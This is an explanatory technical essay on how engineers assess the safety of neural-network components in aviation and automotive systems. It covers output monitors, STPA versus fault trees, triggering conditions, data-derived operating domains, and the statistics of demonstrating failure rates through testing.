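Suppose that the light aircraft's camera network gives a wrong output in 1 encounter in 100, and that a monitor catches 98% of those and tells the pilot that the camera is unreliable. Then

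P(undetected wrong output) = P(wrong output) × P(monitor misses it, given a wrong output)

= 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter

With one conflicting intruder per 1,000 flight hours, this is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, twice the large-airplane limit for a hazardous condition. Without the monitor, the rate would be 100 times the limit. When the monitor catches an error, the pilot goes back to searching by eye, which Cima and colleagues grade as minor. The monitor helps less on an aircraft with no pilot, where they grade even a detected error as hazardous.

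The second factor in the calculation applies only to encounters in which the network is wrong, so the calculation does not assume that the network and the monitor fail independently. Testers must therefore measure the 98% on the network's own errors. Testing the monitor on black images, frozen images and random noise would be much easier, but a monitor might catch 98% of those and only 30% of the cases where the network overlooks a glider in a sharp image. The probability of an undetected error would then be 0.01 × 0.7, or 7 × 10⁻³, which is 35 times the calculated value. A network and a monitor trained on the same images may well share blind spots of this kind.

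Estimating the monitor's miss rate takes a lot of data, because it can only be measured when the network is wrong, and a good network makes few errors. In 10,000 test encounters, the network would be wrong about 100 times, and the monitor would miss about two of those errors. The 95% confidence interval for the monitor's miss rate would then run from about 0.2% to 7%, so the combined failure rate could be anywhere from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. Adding a monitor lets developers meet a less strict error rate for the network, but they also have to demonstrate the monitor's miss rate.

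If the monitor also rejects 1% of correct outputs, it will make 99 false rejections and 98 correct ones in the same 10,000 encounters, so about half of its rejections will be wrong.

For the 2026 safety nets, the monitor's miss rate at the grid points is zero, because the developers checked all of them. The remaining failures in the fault tree are conventional: hardware failures, errors in the program that searches the list, and wrong inputs. This is the strongest argument for guarding a network, but it requires having the table.

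### Monitoring a camera

Nobody can make a table of right answers for camera images, because even a single 512-by-512-pixel tile has too many possible values to list, and there is no formula for whether a tile contains an aircraft. A monitor that receives only the image can check whether the image resembles the training data, but not whether the network's answer is right.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives detailed measurements for such a monitor in the simulated braking system mentioned earlier. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, the system passes the camera image to a pedestrian-detection network. If the network detects a pedestrian, the monitor examines the part of the image around the detection.

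The monitor is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds it from them. Its developers trained it on images from the training data, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the detection and the car does not brake. The developers switched the monitor off for objects within 10 meters, where it could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders.

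An independent team tested the network with and without the monitor. These are the results for the 92,592 images taken within 50 meters:

| | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 178 | 21 |
| Missed pedestrians | 165 | 2,927 |

The monitor removed 88% of the network's false detections at this distance, and 93% within 80 meters. Without it, the system would have exceeded its limit of one false detection per 1,000 images. Most of the remaining false detections were badly fitting boxes around distant children, so braking would have been correct. The test images also included cubes and pyramids as objects that should not trigger braking, and the monitor rejected every one that the network had mistaken for a pedestrian. But these were simple shapes on an otherwise empty simulated road, and the paper acknowledges that its negative examples had little variety.

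The monitor also made missed pedestrians almost 18 times as common, raising the miss rate from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the project's limit of 7%. In the fault tree, the monitor adds an AND gate for braking without cause and an OR gate for a missed pedestrian, because the car now fails to brake if either the network misses the person or the monitor rejects the detection. This trade-off makes some sense for a driver's aid but would be harder to defend in a car without a driver.

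The published breakdown by type of pedestrian covers the three people in the verification images. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of a male construction worker, 203 were of a child and 13 were of a woman in business clothes. The network itself missed the construction worker in only 54 of more than 67,000 images. The monitor seems to have rejected him because he looked different from the people in the training images, who were two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The developers had built the monitor to reject unfamiliar objects, but they had no reason to expect this result. It had added only 20 misses on their own test images, which showed a man and a woman in casual or business casual clothes.

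Counting images may understate the effect on a real encounter. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so one bad image could stop the car from braking for that person. However, the car braked in all 25 main simulated runs with pedestrians, four of which used the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 meters ahead.

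SMIRK's monitor also cannot catch a missed pedestrian, because it runs only after the network has detected one. For the light aircraft, a missed glider is the more serious error, so a monitor would have to examine images in which the network had found nothing. SMIRK's developers first gave the autoencoder the whole image. It responded to large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the background hid the small differences made by a single object. They solved this by cropping the image to the network's detection. When the network misses a glider, there is no detection to crop to, and the autoencoder will treat a whole image of ordinary sky with a few pixels of wing as familiar.

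## The case for analyzing unsafe control instead of failure

Error rates, proofs and monitors all deal with wrong outputs from the learned component. Some safety engineers think the analysis should start instead with the commands in a system. They work out when each command would be dangerous, then look for causes, which may or may not include a failure. They take this approach because an accident can happen while every part of a system works as designed, and a tree of failures would leave out such an accident.

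### Leveson's argument

This view comes mainly from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with the usual way of handling complexity, which is to divide a system into parts, study each part alone and combine the results. This works for weight, because the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole. For safety, it works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the system, do not affect each other through feedback loops, and interact in ways that can be examined two parts at a time.

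Leveson accepts that these conditions held well enough for older electromechanical equipment. She argues that software has since made systems so interconnected that safety depends on how the parts interact, even when each one meets its requirements. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software treated sensor noise from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface.

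The light aircraft has a feedback loop too. An alert makes the pilot turn, the turn changes where the camera points, and the camera's view determines whether the alert continues. The earlier fault tree omits this loop because it represents a missed intruder as a single yes-or-no event in each encounter.

Leveson also objects to the probabilities. The events in a fault tree must be random enough to have a probability, and she says software and people do not meet this condition. Pai would reply that the inputs are random even if the program is not.

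In her own model, safety is a control problem. A system stays safe as long as its controllers, which can be people, software or organizations, keep it within constraints such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Control can fail because of a broken part, but also because of missing feedback, bad requirements or confusing procedures. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis based on this model.

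### Losses, hazards and the control loop

STPA has four steps. In the first, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the light aircraft, the losses might be death or injury (L-1) and damage to the aircraft (L-2). A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst surroundings:

- H-1: The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft [L-1, L-2].
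- H-2: The aircraft comes too close to the ground outside a landing [L-1, L-2].

"The camera fails" would not belong on this list, because it is a possible cause of H-1. Leveson and Thomas want to keep causes out at this stage so that the team does not settle on the obvious ones. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the aircraft must keep a minimum distance from other aircraft".

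In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback they receive. The pilot commands the aircraft to turn, climb or descend. The two detection channels send tracks to the alerting function, which warns the pilot. Each controller bases its commands on a process model, which is the information it has about the situation. The alerting function's process model is its list of tracks, and the pilot's is a mental picture of the traffic. Many dangerous commands come from a process model that no longer matches the real situation.

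In this diagram, an alert is strictly feedback rather than a command, because the pilot has authority over the alerting function. Leveson and Thomas say such distinctions rarely affect the result, because an analyst who labels a signal as feedback will still consider its absence or delay in the last step. The analysis below nonetheless treats the alert as a command, because a pilot who has not seen the intruder will probably act on it.

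### Four kinds of unsafe control action

In the third step, the team looks for situations in which each command would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways.

| Kind | Alert from the alerting function | Turn by the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No alert while an unseen intruder is on a collision course | No turn while an intruder is on a collision course |
| Provided | Alert about a nonexistent aircraft just before landing | Turn toward an intruder |
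| Too early, too late or out of order | Alert leaves too little time to find the intruder and turn | Turn begins too late to avoid the intruder |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Alert ends while an unseen intruder is still converging | Turn continues into the path of other traffic |

The first three entries for the alert closely match the lost, false and late alerts in the earlier hazard table. That table had no row for an alert that ends too soon, although an analyst could have counted it as an unannounced loss. The STPA table also has a column for the pilot, and the analyst asks the same four questions about the pilot as about the software.

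Each unsafe control action has to name the controller, the kind of error, the command, the situation and the hazard. Here are two in full:

- UCA-1: The alerting function stops providing the traffic alert while an intruder that the pilot has not seen is still converging [H-1].
- UCA-2: The pilot provides a turn back to the original course while the intruder is still close on that side [H-1].

The description of an unsafe control action must include the situation, because turning back to the original course is normally what the pilot should do. Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete, but that doesn't make a list of situations complete. For a camera, the possible situations are as hard to list as the possible images.

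The team also keeps an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists. The pilot might see the intruder through the window in time, but in STPA the team considers the worst case, in which the pilot doesn't.

### A scenario in which nothing fails

In the last step of STPA, the team works out how each unsafe control action could happen. A controller might break down, follow a bad rule, receive an unsafe command from another controller, or have a wrong process model. STPA still covers failures in the rest of the system, because the team also looks for cases where a command is correct but is not carried out, such as when a pilot commands a turn but a control surface is jammed.

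Suppose the light aircraft's camera covers 30 degrees on either side of the nose. A glider with no transponder approaches from 20 degrees to the left. The network detects it, the tracker confirms the track, and the alerting function warns the pilot in good time. The pilot cannot see the glider but turns right by 30 degrees, as the training for the device recommends. The glider is now about 50 degrees to the left, outside the camera's view. After a few seconds without a detection, the tracker deletes the track, as its specification requires, and the alert ends (UCA-1). The pilot concludes that the glider has gone and turns back toward the glider's path (UCA-2).

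The network made no error in this encounter, which would count as a success in a test of the camera channel. The tracker needs a rule for deleting old tracks, or the display would fill up with aircraft that had left. But the pilot had no way to tell whether the glider had flown away or had only left the camera's view. The system therefore needs a new requirement that the alerting function must not end an alert just because the intruder has left the camera's view. The function could keep predicting the glider's position for longer or show the pilot that contact has been lost.

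An experienced team using guidewords might find this problem by asking what happens if the tracker deletes a track "early". STPA makes it harder to overlook, because its diagram includes the pilot and the aircraft's motion as well as the software. But finding such scenarios still takes imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal version of this step, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

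### A wingman flown by a neural network

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to a learned component with a conventional backup. They planned a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman would be a modified F-16 or Learjet with a safety pilot on board.

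The network sends its commands to a run time assurance filter. If a command would take the wingman too close to the lead or out of its permitted airspace, the filter replaces it with the closest safe command. A control selector then passes either the filter's command or the safety pilot's to the aircraft. A separate envelope monitor switches the selector to the pilot if the pilot asks for control or if the aircraft exceeds limits on quantities such as speed and roll.

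The team started from five kinds of loss and six hazards. Two of the hazards, losing the test data and not completing the planned test, do not involve injury or damage. The appendix tables list 69 distinct unsafe control actions and 86 numbered requirements. Of the unsafe control actions, 27 concern signals inside the wingman and the other 42 concern a single signal from the lead aircraft to the wingman.

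These totals are a poor measure of how much the analysis discovered. Most of the 42 come from taking each quantity in the lead's position report, such as airspeed or remaining fuel, and asking what happens if it is wrong or missing. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting requirements are repetitive and describe the tables as work in progress. Ten requirements, including the one for fuel, have the lead report an unreasonable value as "an invalid orientation rate", apparently because someone copied the text from another row.

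The entries on the hand-over between the network, the filter and the pilot are more informative. These are the main ones:

| Unsafe control action | Cause given | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Filter sends an unsafe command | No command arrives from the network | Filter works from the network's last command |
| Filter sends no command when one is necessary | No safe command exists | Filter alerts the pilot |
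| Filter sends no command when one is necessary | Crew switched the filter off, then on again when the aircraft was already too close or outside its airspace | Interface warns the crew before they switch it on |
| Monitor does not switch to the pilot when it should | Fault in the monitor | Monitor informs the pilot of faults and switches to the pilot by default |
| Monitor switches to the pilot too late | Fault in the monitor | The same |
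| Monitor switches to the pilot without need | Noisy measurements near a limit | Network and filter stay within the limits despite noise |
| Monitor gives the pilot the wrong status | Error in the monitor | Monitor reports the correct status, or the crew follows a contingency plan |
| Pilot takes over too late | Distraction, or loss of sight of the lead | Pilot ends the test |

The three rows about the monitor's switching concern its signal to the selector. The paper also lists a fourth unsafe control action for that signal, switching too early, which has the same cause and requirement as switching without need. In the row about switching the filter off and on again, no part has failed, so a list of component failures could easily omit this case. But several of the other causes are ordinary faults that a fault tree would also contain. The requirement for a late switch only repeats the one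 for a missing switch and sets no time limit.

A fault tree might also have shown more clearly how the rows combine. The monitor reports its own faults to the pilot, so a single fault could both transfer control to the pilot and suppress the notice of the transfer. The selector has its own status signal, which might warn the pilot in time. An analyst looking for minimal cut sets would check whether that signal is independent of the monitor, while the STPA tables consider each signal separately.

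The analysis led the team to add signals between the crew, the network, the filter and the data recorder, and to require a check that the wingman starts far enough from the lead and from the edge of its airspace.

The analysis found much less about the network itself. Only four of the 69 unsafe control actions concern the network's output. The only cause given for a dangerous command is training that did not include the safety constraints, and the remedy is to penalize violations during training or to train with the filter switched on. STPA treats the network as a black box that could issue any command, so it needs no error rate for the network, but it also does not explain which images or situations will produce a bad command.

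### Triggering conditions in road vehicles

Khatun, Wagner and colleagues report in *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis for Automated* that ISO 26262, a car industry standard, similarly defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". Under that definition, it is not a hazard if a car's camera works perfectly but cannot make out a pedestrian against the sun.

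ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a failure. It distinguishes a functional insufficiency from the triggering condition that exposes it. For example, if a network performs badly on low-contrast images, that is a functional insufficiency, and low sun behind a pedestrian is a triggering condition for it. The car is in danger only when both are present, so the insufficiency can go unnoticed for years in a place where the weather rarely produces triggering conditions.

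*Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles* (Shastry, 2018) gives two other examples that ISO 26262 does not explicitly cover. Dirt on the lens of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can make the car detect an obstacle that is not there. Faded paint can prevent a lane recognition system from detecting that two lanes merge.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Khatun and colleagues consider the unknown hazardous scenarios the most critical. To find them, they suggest varying the parameters of known hazardous scenarios in simulation. For the light aircraft, the team could take an encounter that the network handles badly and vary the sun's height, the haze and the color of the ground. This method finds scenarios similar to known ones, but it cannot vary parameters that the simulation leaves out.

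### Low sun in a fault tree

A triggering condition does not have to stay outside the fault tree. Suppose the team defines low sun as a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon, with the intruder within 20 degrees of it. In tests, 4% of encounters meet this definition, and the network misses the intruder in 16% of them. In all other encounters, it misses 0.375%. Then

P(miss) = P(low sun) × P(miss given low sun) + P(other conditions) × P(miss given other conditions)

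= 0.04 × 0.16 + 0.96 × 0.00375

= 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.01

This is the camera channel's earlier miss rate of 1 in 100, split between two branches under an OR gate. The low-sun branch is an AND gate with two inputs, "low sun" and "network misses the intruder in low sun". The first input is a basic event with a probability, but it isn't a failure, because the sun is low every morning and evening. Fault tree notation has a symbol, the INHIBIT gate, for a cause that has an effect only under a stated condition.

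Splitting the rate is useful because low sun accounts for 64% of the misses but only 4% of the encounters. The manufacturer could exclude low sun from the operational design domain and tell pilots not to rely on the camera in those conditions. The miss rate in the remaining conditions would be 1 in 267. The exclusion would not make flying toward the sun safer, especially since the sun also dazzles the pilot.

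The same method works for the glider that leaves the camera's view. The triggering condition is a turn that takes an intruder without a transponder out of view. The tracker then always deletes the track, so the conditional probability is 1. If 1 in 20 encounters with such intruders includes this kind of turn, the alert ends too soon about five times as often as the network misses a glider. In this case, the team would do better to change the deletion rule than to keep its probability in the tree.

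In both examples, someone had to find the triggering condition first. An unknown condition falls under the "other conditions" branch, where it contributes to the total only in proportion to how often it occurred during testing. If it never occurred in the test flights, the calculated risk is too low.

### The missing probability

Engineers who still use fault trees object that STPA produces no probability. A complete list of unsafe control actions, with a requirement against each, cannot show that a hazardous condition stays below its objective of about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. It also does little to help the team decide which of 86 requirements to spend the most money on. The team can rank requirements by the losses they are meant to prevent, but those addressing two causes of the same collision rank equally even if one cause is a thousand times more likely.

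Leveson and Thomas do not really dispute this. They say that STPA is not meant to settle whether the best or the worst case is more likely. They also doubt the value of calculated rates, citing a battery manufacturer that had predicted one venting cell in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries then malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A calculated rate can be badly wrong, but an aircraft still needs some evidence that its hazards are rare enough.

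The objection that STPA produces no probabilities is weaker for hand-written software. A conventional fault tree would not give a probability for the rule that deletes the glider's track either, so STPA is at no disadvantage there. The objection is serious for a neural network that misses 1 intruder in 100, because developers cannot remove those misses by writing a better requirement, and whether the aircraft is acceptable depends on how often they happen.

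Defenders of the aviation process also say that Leveson interprets "failure" too narrowly. They read ARP4761A as already including requirements errors and unintended interactions between systems, because the analysis begins with the loss or malfunction of a function rather than with a broken part. The glider scenario partly supports them, since it ends in an unannounced loss of the warning with a threat present, and the hazard table already has a row for that.

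However, the FAA does not count an error as a failure, so the hazard table can list the right effect while the fault tree below it omits the cause. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) similarly argues that the original edition of ARP 4761 has limited effectiveness for complex modern aircraft, in which flawed requirements and harmful interactions have become much harder to recognize.

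Each side concedes a good deal to the other. Leveson treats chains of failures as a subset of her model and includes component failures among the causes that STPA must find. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, was wary of generalizing from a comparison based on one reworked example, but in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (Ladkin, 2014) he agreed that engineers "have to do better" than the traditional methods. The FAA has also sponsored a joint study of whether STPA could support safety assessment and certification, carried out by its own specialists and others from EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

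The wingman analysis shows how the two methods connect in practice. Hobbs and colleagues write that no system is perfect, so designers will have to decide how often the filter may let an unsafe command through and how often it may correct a safe one. STPA identified both errors, but the acceptable rates and the evidence that the filter meets them have to come from elsewhere.

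## Can a failure probability be defined and demonstrated?

Butler and Finelli agree with Pai, against Leveson, that random inputs can give a program a failure probability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they start from the view that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. They add that its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order, so its errors also arrive at random. However, they reject the idea that anyone could measure the error rate of a life-critical system. A failure probability can therefore have a clear meaning and still be impossible to demonstrate.

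### The same detector at two airfields

A failure probability depends on both the network and its operating conditions, so it can differ between two owners of the same aircraft. Suppose testers keep the earlier low-sun group, split the light aircraft's other encounters into two groups by what is behind the intruder, and measure the camera channel's miss rate in each group. One owner flies from a lowland airfield in summer, and another from a mountain airfield in winter.

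| Encounter | Miss rate | Share in the lowlands, summer | Share in the mountains, winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder against the sky | 0.2% | 80% | 45% |
| Intruder against the ground | 1.25% | 16% | 40% |
| Low sun | 16% | 4% | 15% |
| Overall miss rate | | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The two aircraft carry identical equipment, but the second misses three times as many intruders. A manufacturer that tested only in the lowlands could truthfully advertise a miss rate of 1 in 100, but that figure would mislead customers who fly in the mountains.

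A new season, region or mix of traffic changes the shares in this table, while a new camera or a scratched windshield changes the miss rates. The manufacturer can calculate the effect of new shares, but has to repeat the tests after changing the camera.

The calculation on paper works only if the miss rate within each group is the same everywhere. The lowland tests were flown over green fields, and a white glider may be much harder to see over snow. The testers would then need a fourth group, and they might not know it until they had flown in the mountains. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) described this problem for conventional software. It reported that a product's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

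### Per image, per encounter and per hour

Engineers quote error rates per image, per encounter and per flight hour. The rate per flight hour is the failure probability per encounter multiplied by the number of encounters per flight hour, as in the light aircraft's fault tree. Converting a rate per image into a rate per encounter is harder, because the result depends on how the software combines the images. The table below compares Pai's sign detector with the light aircraft's traffic detector in the head-on encounter described earlier, where the tracker needs three detections in a row. In that encounter, only five images arrive early enough to leave the pilot 12 seconds. Every run of three among those five includes the third image, so missing the third image alone makes the alert late.

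| | Sign detector | Traffic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate per image | 10% | 10% |
| Detections needed | Any 6 of 12 | 3 in a row out of 5 |
| Failures per encounter | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.125 |
| Encounters per flight hour | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Failures per flight hour | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |

With the same miss rate per image, the sign detector fails once in 20,000 encounters and the light aircraft's system fails once in 8. The calculation assumes independent misses, which makes the sign detector look better than it is. Per flight hour, the light aircraft's system fails only five times as often as the sign detector, because the aircraft rarely meets conflicting traffic.

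Some systems fail as soon as any output is wrong. For these, Butler and Finelli give a direct conversion from inputs to hours. If p is the probability of failure per input and the system handles K inputs per hour, then

P(failure within t hours) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

A system that handles 10 inputs per second and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission must have a failure probability per input below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A neural network that processes camera images could not realistically meet that limit, but it does not need to if the tracker can tolerate occasional misses.

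The right unit also depends on the hazard. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate over time for a system that is always in control, and a probability per demand for one that acts only when something else has gone wrong. A traffic detector needs both, because it can miss an intruder only during an encounter but can raise a false alert at any time during the flight.

### Operating conditions derived from data

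Someone has to describe the conditions of use before anyone can sample them. Experts usually write this description, the operational design domain, early in development, when they know the limits on altitude or speed but not how these depend on each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, January 2026) proposes deriving the domain from data recorded in operation instead.

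Each recorded state of the system becomes an anchor point, surrounded by a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions are wider where records lie close together and narrower around isolated ones. If αᵢ is the value that anchor i gives to a new state, the combined value is

α = 1 − (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₙ)

Two anchors that each give 0.8 produce 0.96 together, and four produce 0.998. The state counts as inside the domain if α reaches a threshold. The developers use held-out records to set this threshold so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of normal states. If they also have examples from outside the domain, the program shrinks the nearest functions until those examples fall outside.

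The test cases were the simplified vertical and horizontal versions of ACAS X. Their true operating ranges are known, so the derived domain could be compared with them at a million points.

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold for excluding 10% of normal states | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Accepted points that were truly inside | Over 99% | Over 99% |
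| Points truly inside that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The method rarely accepted a state it should have rejected, but it rejected about half of the true domain. The recorded encounters included no states from those parts, so a cautious description would be expected to reject them. The method also handles gaps in the data. When Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data, the simplest alternative, a convex hull around all the anchors, wrongly accepted 55% of points from the missing region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples of what to exclude.

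They caution that the domain contains the conditions in which data are plentiful, whether or not the system is safe there. They did not test what happens when conditions change between development and service. Each state in the test case is a short list of numbers such as altitude and speed, and the space of such states is much easier to enclose than the space of camera images.

The larger gap for a fault tree is that a boundary does not include how often each state occurs. The program deletes repeated records before it places the anchors, so a state that occurs every day counts the same as one that occurred once. The airfield calculation needs each condition's share as well as the list of conditions.

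### Local error rates weighted by use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate both the shares and the error rates. They define the failure probability as the chance that a network misclassifies the next random input, which is the same sum as Pai's. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The smallest distance between two known inputs with different labels gives the maximum size.
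2. Estimate how much of the network's use falls in each cell, by smoothing the recorded inputs into a continuous distribution.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell, run the network on them and count the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use, and add up the results.

The last step works like the airfield calculation, but with many more rows. Dong and colleagues also carry the uncertainty of each estimate through to the total, so they can state an upper bound on it.

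Many cells contain no recorded input, so nobody knows their correct label. For these cells, the method uses the label the network gives most often. If a cell contains known inputs with different labels, the method counts the whole cell as wrong.

The team tried this on three artificial data sets, in which each input is a point in a square.

| Data set | Ordinary test error | Average error over all cells | Error weighted by use |
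|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, 62,500 cells | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data, 62,500 cells | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data, 250,000 cells | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting inputs by how often they occur in use makes the error almost two thirds higher than the unweighted average. The network makes most of its mistakes near the border between the two classes, where most inputs also fall.

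The comparison with the ordinary test error is more troubling. The method assumes that the data represent actual use. If the test inputs do too, the test error estimates the same probability, and the two figures should roughly agree. But the weighted figure is lower than the test error by a factor of nearly 4 in the main example and nearly 10 with sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks being robust to small changes in their inputs. The voting rule may be another reason. If a network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote treats its wrong label as correct, and the error is not counted. The gap is widest with sparse data, which leave the most empty cells. Dong and colleagues concede that voting is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in whole regions.

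The upper bounds also need care. The paper gives 0.4899% for the main example, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Its formula produces that bound only if the column labeled as variance actually contains standard deviations. If the label is right, the bound should be about 0.88%.

A 256-by-256-pixel color image has 196,608 values, far too many to divide into cells. The team therefore used a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the distribution of images in use over those numbers, and tested only a random sample of small regions around real images. The main case study was a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment and has to recognize six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. A guideword analysis found that misclassification could lead to erratic steering and unsafe distances. The team then built a fault tree with "loss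 of a safe distance" as the top event and misclassification as one of its basic events.

The estimates for that basic event stabilized as the team sampled more regions, and they fell when the team trained the network on deliberately disturbed images. But on a real wheeled robot that reads five traffic signs, the same kind of training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

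The case study links a hazard analysis to a measured error rate, but it does not demonstrate that the robot is safe enough. It sets no numerical target for the top event. Dong and colleagues would like to base one on the record of human divers and remote operators, but note that such data are scarce. Their estimate also covers only whether the network classifies objects correctly, leaving position, tracking and the timing of detection to later work. A traffic detector that identified every glider correctly but a few seconds too late would therefore get a perfect score on this measure.

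### The rule of three

The amount of evidence needed for a given claim follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see none, they can reject with 95% confidence any value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

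(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The same reasoning applies to hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T.

| Claim | Evidence needed, with no failures | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter | 15,000 encounters | Pai's limit per sign |
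| 10⁻³ per flight hour (minor) | 3,000 hours | One aircraft flying for four months without a break |
| 10⁻⁵ per flight hour (major) | 300,000 hours | 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each |
| 10⁻⁷ per flight hour (hazardous) | 30 million hours | The world's jet transports for about five months |
| 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (catastrophic) | 3 billion hours | The world's jet transports for 40 years |

These are minimum figures. If the system fails once in the test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the number of encounters required rises from 15,000 to almost 24,000. A system must also be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, ten times better than required, would still fail at least once in about a quarter of 15,000-encounter tests.

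Counting hours can be badly misleading for missed intruders. A test of 3,000 hours in the light aircraft would contain only about three encounters. A detector that never gave a warning would fail to warn of a conflict only once in 1,000 hours, which meets the objective for a minor condition. Testers therefore have to count encounters. Collecting 15,000 encounters in ordinary flying would take 15 million hours, so testers would have to stage or simulate most of them.

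### Two papers on the limits of testing

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, used similar arithmetic to argue that testing can never establish the reliability of life-critical software. They considered a system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in 10 hours. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would run for 114 years before one of them failed.

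They also examined a popular shortcut, in which developers fix each error as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a model to a program from which programmers had removed six errors. According to the model, programmers would need to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in the same period, finding that no available method could show that complex software met a requirement such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. But they do not think such targets are meaningless. By their figures, that rate means about a one in ten chance that the failure ever occurs in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which seems reasonable to ask for. They also think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when everything around it has them.

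The evidence includes test records from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time to failure that the testers could claim at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average they could claim. Testing finds the common errors before the rare ones, so each improvement takes proportionally longer to demonstrate than the last. In some large systems, about a third of the errors each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

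Both papers are about hand-written programs, but their argument only involves counting failures, so it applies equally to programs produced by a training algorithm. The argument does not rule out modest claims. Butler and Finelli describe rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour as moderate reliability, and the sign detector's target falls within that range. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that a developer who only follows a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce the risk. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can set an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for avionics.

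### Simulated encounters

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly on each one. Testers can then compress centuries of use into a feasible test. By their formula, a system that receives one input per month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 16 days of testing to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. They set this exception aside because a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second.

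Missed intruders fit the exception rather well, if one treats a whole encounter as a single input. With one conflict per 1,000 flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to one failure in a million encounters. By the rule of three, that takes 3 million simulated encounters without a failure. If each takes a second to run, one computer would finish in 35 days. (False alerts get no such help, because the detector can produce one from any image.)

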